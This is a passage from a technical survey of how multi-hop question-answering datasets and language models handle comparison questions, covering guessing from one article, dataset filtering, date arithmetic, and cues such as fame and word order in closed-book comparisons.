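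The version by Trivedi and colleagues, which takes the more confident of the two answers, has a more serious problem with numerical comparisons. Suppose a model sees the articles on Conan Doyle and Tolstoy separately, and its confidence matches the odds worked out above. From Doyle's birth year, it picks Doyle as born first with 70.5% confidence, and from Tolstoy's, 1828, it picks Tolstoy with 86% confidence. The more confident answer, Tolstoy, is correct. If both values are on the same side of the midpoint, the more extreme one always gives the more confident guess, and that guess is right. If they are on opposite sides, both guesses are the same correct answer. A well-calibrated model would therefore get every such question right without seeing both articles together, because choosing the more confident answer in effect compares the two values.

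The BERT model of Min and colleagues works similarly, taking its answer from the paragraph it scores highest. In principle, it could have learned to compare dates through these scores, by scoring earlier birth dates higher on "born first" questions, but its score of 54.46 shows that it didn't. A one-article control should therefore count each answer separately. Good guessing would score up to 75% on ordinary numerical pairs. On closely matched pairs, the score should fall to about 50%, and if it doesn't, the model is getting the answer from somewhere else.

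A model may also answer correctly from memory, without being given both facts. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge whether the supplied text contained enough information to answer each question, including 500 from HotpotQA. When the text was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024, still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from what the models learned in training, but they also list lucky guesses on yes/no questions and on questions with few choices, such as "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" Running the model with no articles would separate memory from guessing based on one article.

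As with bridge questions, a high score on this control doesn't prove that the model ignores the second article when it has both. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the part of the input that a partial-input model never sees, and found that models with the full input mostly adjusted their answers correctly. The equivalent test for a comparison question is to change the date in the second article so that the order reverses.

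Recent tools for generating questions have rules against questions that one article can answer, but the rules still allow questions whose answer can be guessed from one article. *HopWeaver* counts a comparison as multi-hop if no single document contains both facts. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gives the model that writes the questions a "necessity test", which requires that neither of the two texts answer the question alone. This test would exclude "Which writer was from England?" and at least some of the "Are both magazines?" questions. "Who was born first?" passes both rules, even when one person was born in 1820 and the other in 1990, and either date would be enough for a good guess.

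### How 2WikiMultiHopQA chose its comparisons

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, was the first paper to use the three classes as a filter. It replaced the names in the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data with labels to get question patterns. From these it wrote templates for popular kinds of things, such as people, films and albums, and discarded every template that would produce questions in the two weaker classes.

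A program then filled in the templates. It picked two things of the same kind at random, looked up a property that both had in Wikidata, and checked that each value appeared in that thing's Wikipedia article. It dropped numerical questions in which the two values were equal. Random pairs rarely share a nationality, so the answer to most yes/no questions was "no", and the makers rebalanced them. As in the example of the Americans, rebalancing evened out the answers overall but not for each nationality. Birth dates in random pairs are also usually far apart, so someone who read only one article could answer about 75% of "Who was born first?" questions correctly.

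The dataset also has 40,160 bridge-comparison questions, about a fifth of the total. All of them concern two films and compare their directors or producers by date of birth, date of death or nationality. One asks whether the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* are from the same country. It takes four lookups, each in a different article:

```
FAQ -----------> Carlos Atanes ---------> Spanish --+

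+--> same? --> no
The Big Money -> John Paddy Carstairs --> British --+
```

The answer can be written as same(country(director(FAQ)), country(director(The Big Money))). Each branch is a small bridge question, with one lookup for the director and another for the director's country. The four lookups don't make the answer harder to guess, because it is still yes or no.

This example is an "is equal" question, which Min and colleagues put in the middle class. The 2WikiMultiHopQA paper reports removing that class, but this question is still in the dataset, so the rules evidently weren't applied strictly. Keeping it was right, because you need to know both directors' nationalities to tell whether they are the same.

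Better templates alone did not make the questions hard. When the makers trained a single-hop model on part of the data and tested it on the rest, its average F1 was 86.7. They put the 154,878 questions it had solved, 80% of the total, in the training set and split the others among the training, development and test sets. A single-hop model scored 55.9 on those others, so much of the dataset's difficulty comes from this filter.

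The filter has an odd effect on questions with two possible answers. The table shows how a version of HotpotQA's 2018 baseline did on each kind of question in the filtered test set. (Compositional and inference questions are both kinds of bridge question. Inference questions ask for a relation such as "grandfather", which the reader has to work out from two others.)

| Kind of question | Answer EM | Supporting-sentence F1 |
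|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 50.40 | 57.44 |
| Inference | 41.10 | 49.45 |
| Comparison | 26.49 | 65.02 |
| Bridge-comparison | 18.47 | 89.16 |

The baseline was best at finding sentences for the two kinds of question that it answered worst. It found most of the evidence for the bridge-comparison questions but answered less than a fifth of them correctly, far below chance. The most likely reason is the filter, which keeps a question with two possible answers in the test set if the single-hop model chose the wrong one. The test set therefore ends up with questions whose surface cues point to the wrong answer, and another model that follows similar cues will do worse than chance. Some of the baseline's answers may also have been neither of the two candidates.

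Researchers often describe 2WikiMultiHopQA as stricter than HotpotQA, for example in *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), and this is right for one shortcut on bridge questions. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) counted questions that a model could answer by matching words with a single sentence. It found 56 among 5,791 bridge questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA (1%) and 151 among 715 in a subset of HotpotQA (21%). The evidence is weaker for comparison questions. MuSiQue can't add to it because, as *HopWeaver* notes, it has no separate set of comparison questions. Both 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA are still in use, and *QueryFlow* (2026) uses 1,000 questions from each to test a method for finding documents.

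### A study of dates from 2022

Three of the four researchers who made 2WikiMultiHopQA later tested whether models could carry out the steps of a comparison one at a time. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, collected questions about dates of birth and death, mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and added three kinds of probing question to each:

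- finding a date, such as "When was George Washington born?"
- working with dates that the question supplies, such as "Does May 12, 1990 come before July 12, 1637?" or, for questions about who lived longer, "How old was #name when they died?", with the person's name filled in
- the same main question turned round, with "born first" changed to "born later"

The two models tested are long out of date. Only HGN, built for HotpotQA, could answer yes/no questions, and only NumNet+, built for a dataset of arithmetic questions about short texts, could calculate. Both received just the gold paragraphs.

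Before further training, HGN scored 76 F1 on the main questions and 96 on finding dates, but 53% on comparing two dates, which is about chance. In one example, it correctly answered that the painter Willem van Haecht died before the pianist Lotte Backes, but it said yes both when asked whether 12 May 1990 comes before 12 July 1637 and when asked whether it comes after. Ho and colleagues point out that HGN had never seen questions in this form. Training on the new questions raised its score on comparing dates to 100%, but its score on the main questions reached only 83 F1. It could find dates and compare them, but it often failed to do one after the other.

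After training, NumNet+ got 94% of subtractions right when the questions gave only years, but its F1 was 36 when they gave full dates. It could still reach an F1 of 95 on the main questions because most of them need no subtraction, and those that do can usually be answered from years alone. For example, the Polish composer Andrzej Markowski lived from 1924 to 1986 and the French politician François Missoffe from 1919 to 2003, so the years are enough to tell who lived longer. Only a question about two people with nearly equal lifespans would show that NumNet+ couldn't subtract full dates. Its F1 was 82 on questions about who lived longer, compared with 99 on those that only compared dates of birth or death.

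Ho and colleagues also measured whether training on the probing questions improved the answers to the main ones:

| Training questions | HGN, F1 | NumNet+, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions only | 77.1 | 84.6 |
| Main and finding dates | 78.4 | 92.0 |
| Main and working with dates | 79.1 | 88.9 |
| Main and turned round | 81.0 | 48.5–53.0 |
| All four | 82.7 | 94.9 |

The largest gain was 10.3 points, for NumNet+ with all the questions. Most of it came from practice at finding dates, which alone added 7.5 points. In the fourth row, NumNet+ fell to about chance in all three training runs. In this condition it saw pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite answers, such as "Who was born first?" and "Who was born later?" Ho and colleagues suspect that the contradiction confused the model but say they haven't fully investigated it. Adding the new questions to HotpotQA's training data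 hardly changed HGN's score on HotpotQA, which went from 81.1 to 81.4 F1. Date comparisons are a small part of that dataset, with only 114 usable ones in the development set, so even a real improvement on them would barely change the overall score.

### Later tests of the operation itself

More recent work also suggests that models trained on questions about time mostly learn the particular dataset. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on questions that involve either calculating with dates or understanding the order of events. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the training dataset, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on a different dataset meant to test the same skill. They also had GPT-4o rate how much each of 8,530 questions demanded of 18 abilities. Calculation was the most demanded ability in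 only 15 questions, or 1,288 including ties, and knowledge mattered more. A good score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate with dates.

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) isolates the calculation by having models add 250 days to a given date. GPT-5 was right 88–97% of the time, depending on the wording of the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.1 67–85%. Wrong answers were typically more than 100 days out, so the calculation was going badly wrong rather than slipping by a day. In another task, models must decide whether someone who starts preparing on one date and needs 250 days will be ready by another. This requires reading two dates in unusual formats, adding the days and comparing the result with the deadline, though random guessing would be right half the time.

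| Model | Answering directly | Asked to write out steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54–63% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41–48% | 43–47% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The results can't show which step failed, and Gaere and von Wangenheim leave separate tests of subtracting and comparing dates to future work. *TIME* (2025) has questions about which of two events lasted longer, the nearest later counterpart to "Who lived longer?". But it describes the events instead of giving the times, so a wrong answer may come from failing to find the times.

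*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two numbers is larger. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were always right. When one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and seven small open models 50–70%. GPT-4.1's errors were most common when the numbers were close. A simple classifier trained on the small models' internal states could tell which number was larger at least 93% of the time, so these models had the information but often failed to use it in their answers.

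Matched pairs stop a model from guessing from one article, but their close numbers also make the comparison harder, so a model can find both facts and still get the answer wrong. A test should therefore include a third condition in which the question states both values and asks only for the comparison. The results of Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models would get nearly all of these right when the values are two birth years written the same way. If a model does, but gets "Who was born first?" wrong when the years aren't given, it has probably failed to find one of the years or attached it to the wrong person. One of the models in the 2022 study attached a date to the wrong person. When asked when the film producer Oliver Unger died, it gave the date for Ross Story, the politician he was being compared with, but it still correctly answered that Story died later.

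## Comparing from memory: stored values against fame and word order

A model asked closed-book whether the Danube or the Nile is longer has to either recall both lengths and compare them or choose on some other basis.

Comparison is a good way to find out which it does. River lengths are on record, so the right answer isn't in dispute. A list of 999 rivers makes 498,501 pairs, and few writers have ever compared the Bega River with the Mystic River, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer for most pairs. When the model picks the wrong river, researchers can also ask it for each length separately. If its lengths are wrong, it lacked the knowledge, but if they put the two rivers in the right order, it had the knowledge and didn't use it.

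### Asking for the numbers and for the winner

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, ran this test on ten open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took ten attributes from Wikidata: the atomic numbers of 118 elements, the populations of 196 countries, the heat of 45 chili peppers, and about 1,000 items each for building heights, city populations, mountain elevations, river lengths, stadium capacities, university enrolments and people's social media followers. They chose the items with the most page views, so even the least viewed are fairly well known.

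They sorted the items for each attribute by value and split the list in half. They then paired each item with one random item from each half, which produced a mixture of near ties and easy cases. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, which used six wordings (three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller) with the two names in both orders. They separately asked for each item's value in three wordings and kept the model's most confident answer.

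They report three scores:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of direct comparisons that the model gets right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share that anyone would get right by comparing the two numbers the model gave.
- Internal consistency is the share of direct comparisons that agree with the model's own numbers.

Qwen3-32B, for example, gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. The real lengths are 49 km and 73 km, so its numbers rank the two rivers wrongly. But in a run where it could reason first, it correctly answered that the Breg is shorter. The correct answer raises its pairwise accuracy, the wrong ranking lowers its numerical accuracy, and the mismatch between the two lowers its internal consistency.

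Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout. The models often picked the wrong item when their own numbers would have given them the right one. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy didn't rise in step. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked items more accurately through their numbers than some much larger models did, but less accurately when asked to compare the items directly.

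Some of this gap comes from the way Lehmann and colleagues scored the answers. When a reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the truth. They also dropped questions without a usable answer, and Llama3-8B failed to give a usable number 11.4% of the time on average. Both choices make the models' numerical answers look more accurate. But the same rules applied to every model, so they can't easily explain why larger models did better at comparisons when their numerical answers were no more accurate.

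The direct question is also harder by design. The models were instructed to reply with only the name, so they had to find both values and compare them before writing anything. Each separate question asked for only one value.

### Separating four influences

Lehmann and colleagues considered three cues that a model might rely on if it isn't comparing values. One is popularity, which they measured by page views. Another is mention order, since a model may favour whichever name comes first or second. The last is co-occurrence, a name's tendency to appear in the same kinds of text as words such as "longest".

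They measured co-occurrence with word vectors, lists of numbers built so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. For rivers, they averaged the vectors of five words like "longest" to get $v^+$ and of five words like "shortest" to get $v^-$. A river with vector $e$ then scores

$$\cos(e,\; v^+ - v^-),$$

which is high if its name lies in the direction that leads from "short" words to "long" ones. The cue is fallible. On the equivalent scale for mountains, Mount Scenery (887 m) scores higher than Half Dome (2,693 m).

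These cues can be mistaken for knowledge because they often point to the right answer. The more popular country was also the more populous in 68% of pairs, and the figure for cities was 63%. Popularity was no help for buildings, where the figure was 50%. For chemical elements it was only 24%, because the famous ones, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are mostly light.

To pull the influences apart, Lehmann and colleagues labelled every question with four yes/no features:

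| Feature | "Yes" when |
|---|---|
| Popularity | the larger item is also the more popular |
| Order | the larger item comes first in the prompt |
| Co-occurrence | the larger item's name lies closer to the "large" words |
| Own numbers | the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly |

Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations. For each wording, they found the combination with the fewest questions and sampled that many from each of the others. In the resulting subset, whether the larger river is the famous one is unrelated to whether it comes first or whether the model's numbers are right.

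This balancing discarded most of the data. It left Qwen3-32B with 3,872 of its 18,322 river questions, and eight of the ten models with fewer than 100 of roughly 4,700 country questions. The model's numbers are also wrong for half the pairs in the balanced subset, a larger share than in the full set, so the cues had more opportunity to influence its answers than they would in ordinary questions.

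The researchers measured each influence with a risk ratio, the model's accuracy when the feature is present divided by its accuracy when it is absent:

$$RR = \frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{feature present})}{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{feature absent})}.$$

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when the larger river comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. The ratio for order is 70/35, or 2. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Since some models prefer the first name and others the second, Lehmann and colleagues report the ratio for order or its inverse, whichever is larger.

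### What the models relied on

| Influence | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | the strongest of the three cues in every model, and close to 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own numbers | higher in larger models, reaching about 1.5 |

In most small and mid-sized models, swapping the two names in the prompt affected accuracy more than whether the model's own numbers were right. The evidence for popularity and co-occurrence is weaker. Lehmann and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to fully explain each result. For order in Qwen3-1.7B, it would need a risk ratio of at least 3.28 with both the cue and the model's success. For popularity and co-occurrence, 1.1 to 1.6 would be enough, so something correlated with fame, rather than fame itself, could be responsible.

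Comparing ratios between models is risky because the ratio depends on the baseline accuracy. A cue that adds 20 points gives a ratio of 1.5 if it lifts a model from 40% to 60%, but only 1.29 if it lifts one from 70% to 90%. Lehmann and colleagues give this warning themselves, and it weakens their claim that the models' numbers matter more as size grows. Comparing cues within a single model is safer, and in most of the smaller models order outweighed the model's numbers.

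Most models were also less accurate when asked for the smaller item than for the larger one, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Vendrow and colleagues found a more extreme case in commercial models from early 2025 that were given the relevant text. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models got over 85% of the questions wrong, almost always by naming the event that happened first.

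Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choices without using any values. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, using only popularity, co-occurrence and a constant that captures a preference for one position. It correctly predicted the two 1B models' choices 59% and 60% of the time, and the other models' choices 64% to 70% of the time. The regression was more accurate than predictions from the model's own numbers for the smallest models, and slightly less accurate for the largest.

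The result for the smallest models is modest. The regression was right 60% of the time, only 10 points better than chance, so neither source predicted these models' choices well. The regression also had an advantage over the unfitted numbers because it was trained on other choices by the same model.

The researchers next sorted every choice by which of the two predictions it matched:

| Matches the model's numbers | Matches the cue regression | Their reading |
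|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the model used its numbers |
| yes | yes | either is possible |
| no | yes | the model followed cues |
| no | no | unexplained |

They found few choices in the last row and concluded that numbers and cues together account for nearly everything the models did. That goes further than the evidence. With only two possible answers, two coin flips would also "explain" three quarters of the choices, because both miss only a quarter of the time.

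Small models landed more often in the third row, and large ones in the first. Lehmann and colleagues also repeated the ambiguous questions from the second row with the names swapped. In the larger models, about half of these cases stayed ambiguous. About 30% moved to the first row, because the model kept its answer although the cues now pointed the other way. Small and mid-sized models, especially OLMo2-7B, often switched their answer when the order changed.

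### What thinking changes

The three Qwen3 models can write out reasoning before they answer. When Lehmann and colleagues allowed them up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to do this, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points on average, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced subset, the effects of all three cues became negligible for the 8B and 32B models. For the 1.7B model, order mattered less but was still decisive.

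If a model writes down two values and compares them, its answer should almost always match its own numbers, but these models were less consistent than that. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. Sometimes the model skipped the values, sometimes it ran out of tokens, and sometimes it seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit.

In other cases, the numbers in the reasoning differed from those the model gave when asked directly. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier (the real heights are 979 m and 1,534 m). In its reasoning it wrote 1,482 m and 1,547 m, and concluded correctly that Mount Davis is lower. This is a failure under the internal consistency measure, although the answer follows from the numbers the model wrote in its reasoning. The measure therefore understates how often the thinking models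 compared two values.

### When each strategy appears in training

Lehmann and colleagues examined finished models, so they couldn't show where the cues come from. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed similar influences through training. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch, which let them control the text, and saved a copy every 200 steps. For each copy, they fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

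$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + w_f\log\frac{f_1}{f_2} + w_v\log\frac{v_1}{v_2}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model picks the first-named item, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the number of times the training text has mentioned each item so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true values, and $c$ captures a preference for one position. For example, if the question is whether France or Brazil is larger, a preference for the first name favours France. Frequency also favours France, because the corpus mentions it about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times. Only the areas favour Brazil, at 8.51 million km² against 0.55 million km² for France.

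Chan and colleagues measured how much each term mattered by removing it and recording how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. This measures only what a term adds beyond the other two. Countries that people write about more also tend to be larger (the logarithms of frequency and area have a correlation of 0.62), so frequency can partly substitute for area when area is missing.

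Natural text alone didn't teach such small models to compare countries. The researchers therefore mixed in sentences that name two countries and finish with the larger one. They varied the share of these sentences in the training text:

| Share of comparison sentences | What drove the model's choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.01% | frequency, then position until the end |
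| 0.1% | frequency, then a shorter position phase, then true area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | frequency, then true area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly the same in all four cases, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The amount of comparison text determined whether the model ever moved past the position phase. Once comparisons made up 1% of the text, the position phase disappeared.

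To check that the model hadn't simply memorized the comparisons, Chan and colleagues kept 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs out of the comparison sentences in one run. The true areas still predicted the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the rest. This rules out memorizing each pair, but the model may have learned a ranking instead. If it has read that Brazil is larger than France and that France is larger than Ghana, it can put Brazil above Ghana without storing any areas. The regression can't distinguish a model that compares two areas from one that has learned the order.

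Chan and colleagues also changed how often countries appeared in the training text. In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. In the OLMo-2 corpus, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. When they selected text that mentions every country about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they evened out the comparison sentences as well, it nearly vanished, and the true comparison emerged earliest and became strongest. They caution that selecting text this way also changes what it is about, which could affect learning too. Even late in training on ordinary text, the model was more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

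OLMo-2 is a family of models whose training text and intermediate copies are public, so Chan and colleagues could look for the same phases in much larger models that had trained on natural text only. The table shows the results for country area:

| Model | When area took over | Accuracy at the end of this stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | never | 60.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | never | 64.7% |
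| OLMo-2 13B | after about 1 trillion tokens | 74.4% |
| OLMo-2 32B | after about 400 billion tokens | 84.5% |

The two smaller models stayed in the position phase. This fits what Lehmann and colleagues found, that OLMo2-7B often changed its answer when the order of the names changed.

Chan and colleagues then tested the 32B model on nine comparison tasks, including birth years and film release dates, with one test of each task asking for the larger item and another for the smaller. In the earliest public copy of the model, name frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of these 18 tests, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. This suggests the model was choosing familiar names regardless of the question. The later phases mostly came in the same order, though even the 32B model never learned the comparison for some tasks.

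They also recorded how often it gave the same answer in both orders. At the end of this stage of training, it was right in both orders for 78.1% of the pairs on country area. When asked which of two universities has more students, it was right in both orders for only 53.2% of pairs, and its answer changed with the order for another 37.5%. A test that used each pair in one random order would measure its accuracy on universities as about 72%, because an answer that follows word order is right half the time. HotpotQA asks each question in one order only, so a closed-book score on its comparison questions can also include correct answers that depend on word order.

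### Whether a cue is a sensible fallback

If you know little about two cities, the one you have heard of is probably bigger, because newspapers mention large cities more often. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer in which people judged which of two cities had more inhabitants. When they recognised only one of the cities, they chose it in a median of 93% of judgments. The review also cites evidence that people with higher cognitive ability rely more on choosing the recognised city when that works and less when it doesn't. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives an example of the rule failing. Western readers tend to pick Hong Kong as larger than Chongqing, though Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants.

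Lehmann and colleagues argue that the larger models are similarly selective with cues, choosing more sensibly between using their numbers and falling back on cues. They compared choices that only the model's numbers could explain with choices that only the cues could explain. In the 32B models, the two numbers were further apart when only the numbers could explain the choice, by about 0.79 standard deviations. In the 1B models, the difference was 0.04. Choices that followed cues also tended to involve items whose values the model got badly wrong, or for which it gave different values when the wording changed.

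The evidence is also consistent with a model that always adds up the same influences instead of choosing between strategies. Suppose it follows the regression that Chan and colleagues used, with $w_v = 1$, no weight on frequency and $c = 0.4$ in favour of the first name. If the second river is ten times as long as the first, the model picks the first only 13% of the time. If the second is 10% longer, it picks the first 58% of the time, because the difference in length is too small to outweigh the preference for the first name. The values seem to decide one case and the word order the other, but the model does the same calculation in both. On this account, larger models give more weight to the values. Lehmann and colleagues describe their analysis as descriptive, and it can't separate this account from one in which models choose between strategies.

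On either account, the defence works better for popularity than for mention order. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the order carried no information about which river was longer. Picking the first name doesn't lower a model's score if it knows nothing about either river, but these models had usable numbers and would have scored higher by following them. Popularity is also a poor guide to atomic numbers, where the less famous element is the better guess.

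Choosing by fame is still pattern-matching, whether or not it is sensible. The defence of it can be tested, though, because it implies that the cues should stop mattering when a model knows both values well.

### Larger models

Lehmann and colleagues tested only numerical attributes and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their ten attributes include no dates or shared properties such as nationality, both of which HotpotQA comparisons ask about. The work on larger models is less controlled, but some of it addresses the same points.

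Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies. It stated the dates correctly 99% of the time. When asked to compare two people born between 1900 and 1950 without first writing out their dates, it was right only 71.1% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, which is about chance. If it had compared the dates it could state, it would have been right about 98% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that GPT-4 had trained on fewer examples for the earlier decade. It may also have had only a vague sense of when each person lived, which would help when birth years span half a century but hardly at all within a single decade.

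They found the same gap in a controlled experiment. They trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people until it could state nearly all the birth dates. They then trained it to compare the birth months of 50,000 of those people and tested it on the rest. It was right 85.6% of the time when it answered directly and 99.0% when it wrote down the two months first. When it compared fields of study, using an arbitrary ranking of 100 fields, it was right 53.9% of the time when it answered directly and 99.6% when it wrote down the fields first. Knowing the facts was not enough for the model to compare them reliably in one step.

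Current models know more than GPT-4. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna all gave the right age more than 97% of the time for public figures they recognised. But when given the names of invented people, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 18.5% of them, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking a model for a value is therefore an imperfect test of whether it knows the value, particularly for obscure people.

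A model may also have stored a fact that it can't produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it at the right point in its original passage, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed on about a quarter to a third.

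Fame made a large difference to recall in these models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. So a model may choose the more famous name in a comparison because that name's value is easier to retrieve, and not only because the model assumes that famous things are large. With thinking, the GPT-5 and Gemini models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, which may be one reason thinking helped the Qwen3 models compare.

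The comparison is unlikely to be the weak step. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model could find the largest number in a long list in one pass when the numbers were in its prompt. Some larger models also have a preference for position. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), GPT-4 chose the first of two texts describing a product about 75% of the time, and a 70B Mistral model did so 83% of the time. Those choices had no right answer, so the figures don't show how often the preference would override a known fact.

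Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found a different pattern from the one Lehmann and colleagues describe. They asked seven commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, how much attention Japanese and South Korean party manifestos gave to issues such as welfare. They took the correct answers from a project in which trained coders had measured the share of each manifesto that dealt with each issue.

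| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party, out of four, that emphasised the issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis | 22.4% | 37.9% |

These models could rank the parties but couldn't accurately rate how much attention each gave, usually placing them too high on the scale. When the prompt supplied the right levels, accuracy at placing the parties rose to 95.6%, so the scale wasn't the difficulty. Ranking the parties by the levels the models had assigned found the top party in 52.8% of cases, against 60.0% for the direct question. With only 36 cases, that difference is well within chance. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, using the numbers had worked much better than asking the direct question.

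Attia and Chudziak suggest that the difference comes from what people write. River lengths appear in print as numbers, so a model can learn the numbers and still fail to use them. Writers often say that one party cares more about welfare than another, but almost never give the percentages. A model can learn the ranking from such text without learning any numbers, just as the small model trained by Chan and colleagues may have learned a ranking of countries.

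Another difference is that Attia and Chudziak let the models write in prose before giving a verdict, while Lehmann and colleagues asked for only the name. Writing first may have closed part of the gap, as thinking did for Qwen3. Like river lengths, dates of birth are usually stated outright, since biographies nearly always include them. A closed-book question about who was born first is therefore more likely to show the problem Lehmann and colleagues found, where the model can state both values but doesn't use them.

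## Joining two facts without writing out the steps

GPT-4 could state two people's birth dates but often failed to compare them unless it wrote them down first. Bridge questions can expose the same weakness. For example, a model might be asked which team the MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for and be allowed to reply only with the team's name. It has to recall Buddy Hield and then his team, although his name appears in neither the question nor the reply. Researchers call combining facts without writing out the steps latent or implicit reasoning. Small models trained on invented facts are much worse at it on bridge questions than on comparisons because of how they store facts.

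### The compositionality gap

The usual measure is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues defined in 2023. It starts from the two-hop questions whose parts a model answers correctly when it gets them separately, and gives the share of these on which the model misses the whole:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both parts right, whole wrong}}{\text{both parts right}}.$$

Suppose a model gets both parts right on 500 of 1,000 questions, and the whole right on 300 of those 500. Its gap is the share of the 500 that it still gets wrong, which is 200/500, or 40%. If a larger model gets both parts right on 800 questions and the whole right on 480 of them, its gap is also 40%, although it gives 180 more right answers. Scores can therefore rise with model size while the gap stays the same. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, summarize earlier studies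 as finding a considerable gap that did not shrink in larger models.

The gap means something different for comparison questions. A model that gives both birth dates correctly but picks between the two people at random has a gap of 50%. A model that answers both parts of a bridge question correctly but can't join them has a gap near 100%, because a guess at a team or a city is rarely right.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom has a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, a model answered 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of questions such as "When was X's friend born?" It must have been able to answer both parts at least 94% of the time, which makes the gap about 99%. Models of 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters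 all scored 93–94% on single facts and 1% on two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues argue that scale doesn't remove the gap, noting that Press and colleagues found it in models of up to 175 billion parameters, but their own models are far too small to show this.

With real facts, a model can also answer correctly without joining them, because it already knows the combined answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, but it could skip the year because much text mentions Johansson and the United States together, and the United States is a good guess anyway. They therefore dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared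 together in the training text. Invented facts, as in the study by Karmim and colleagues, give tighter control, since the researchers write all the text that mentions them.

### Training far past the point of fitting

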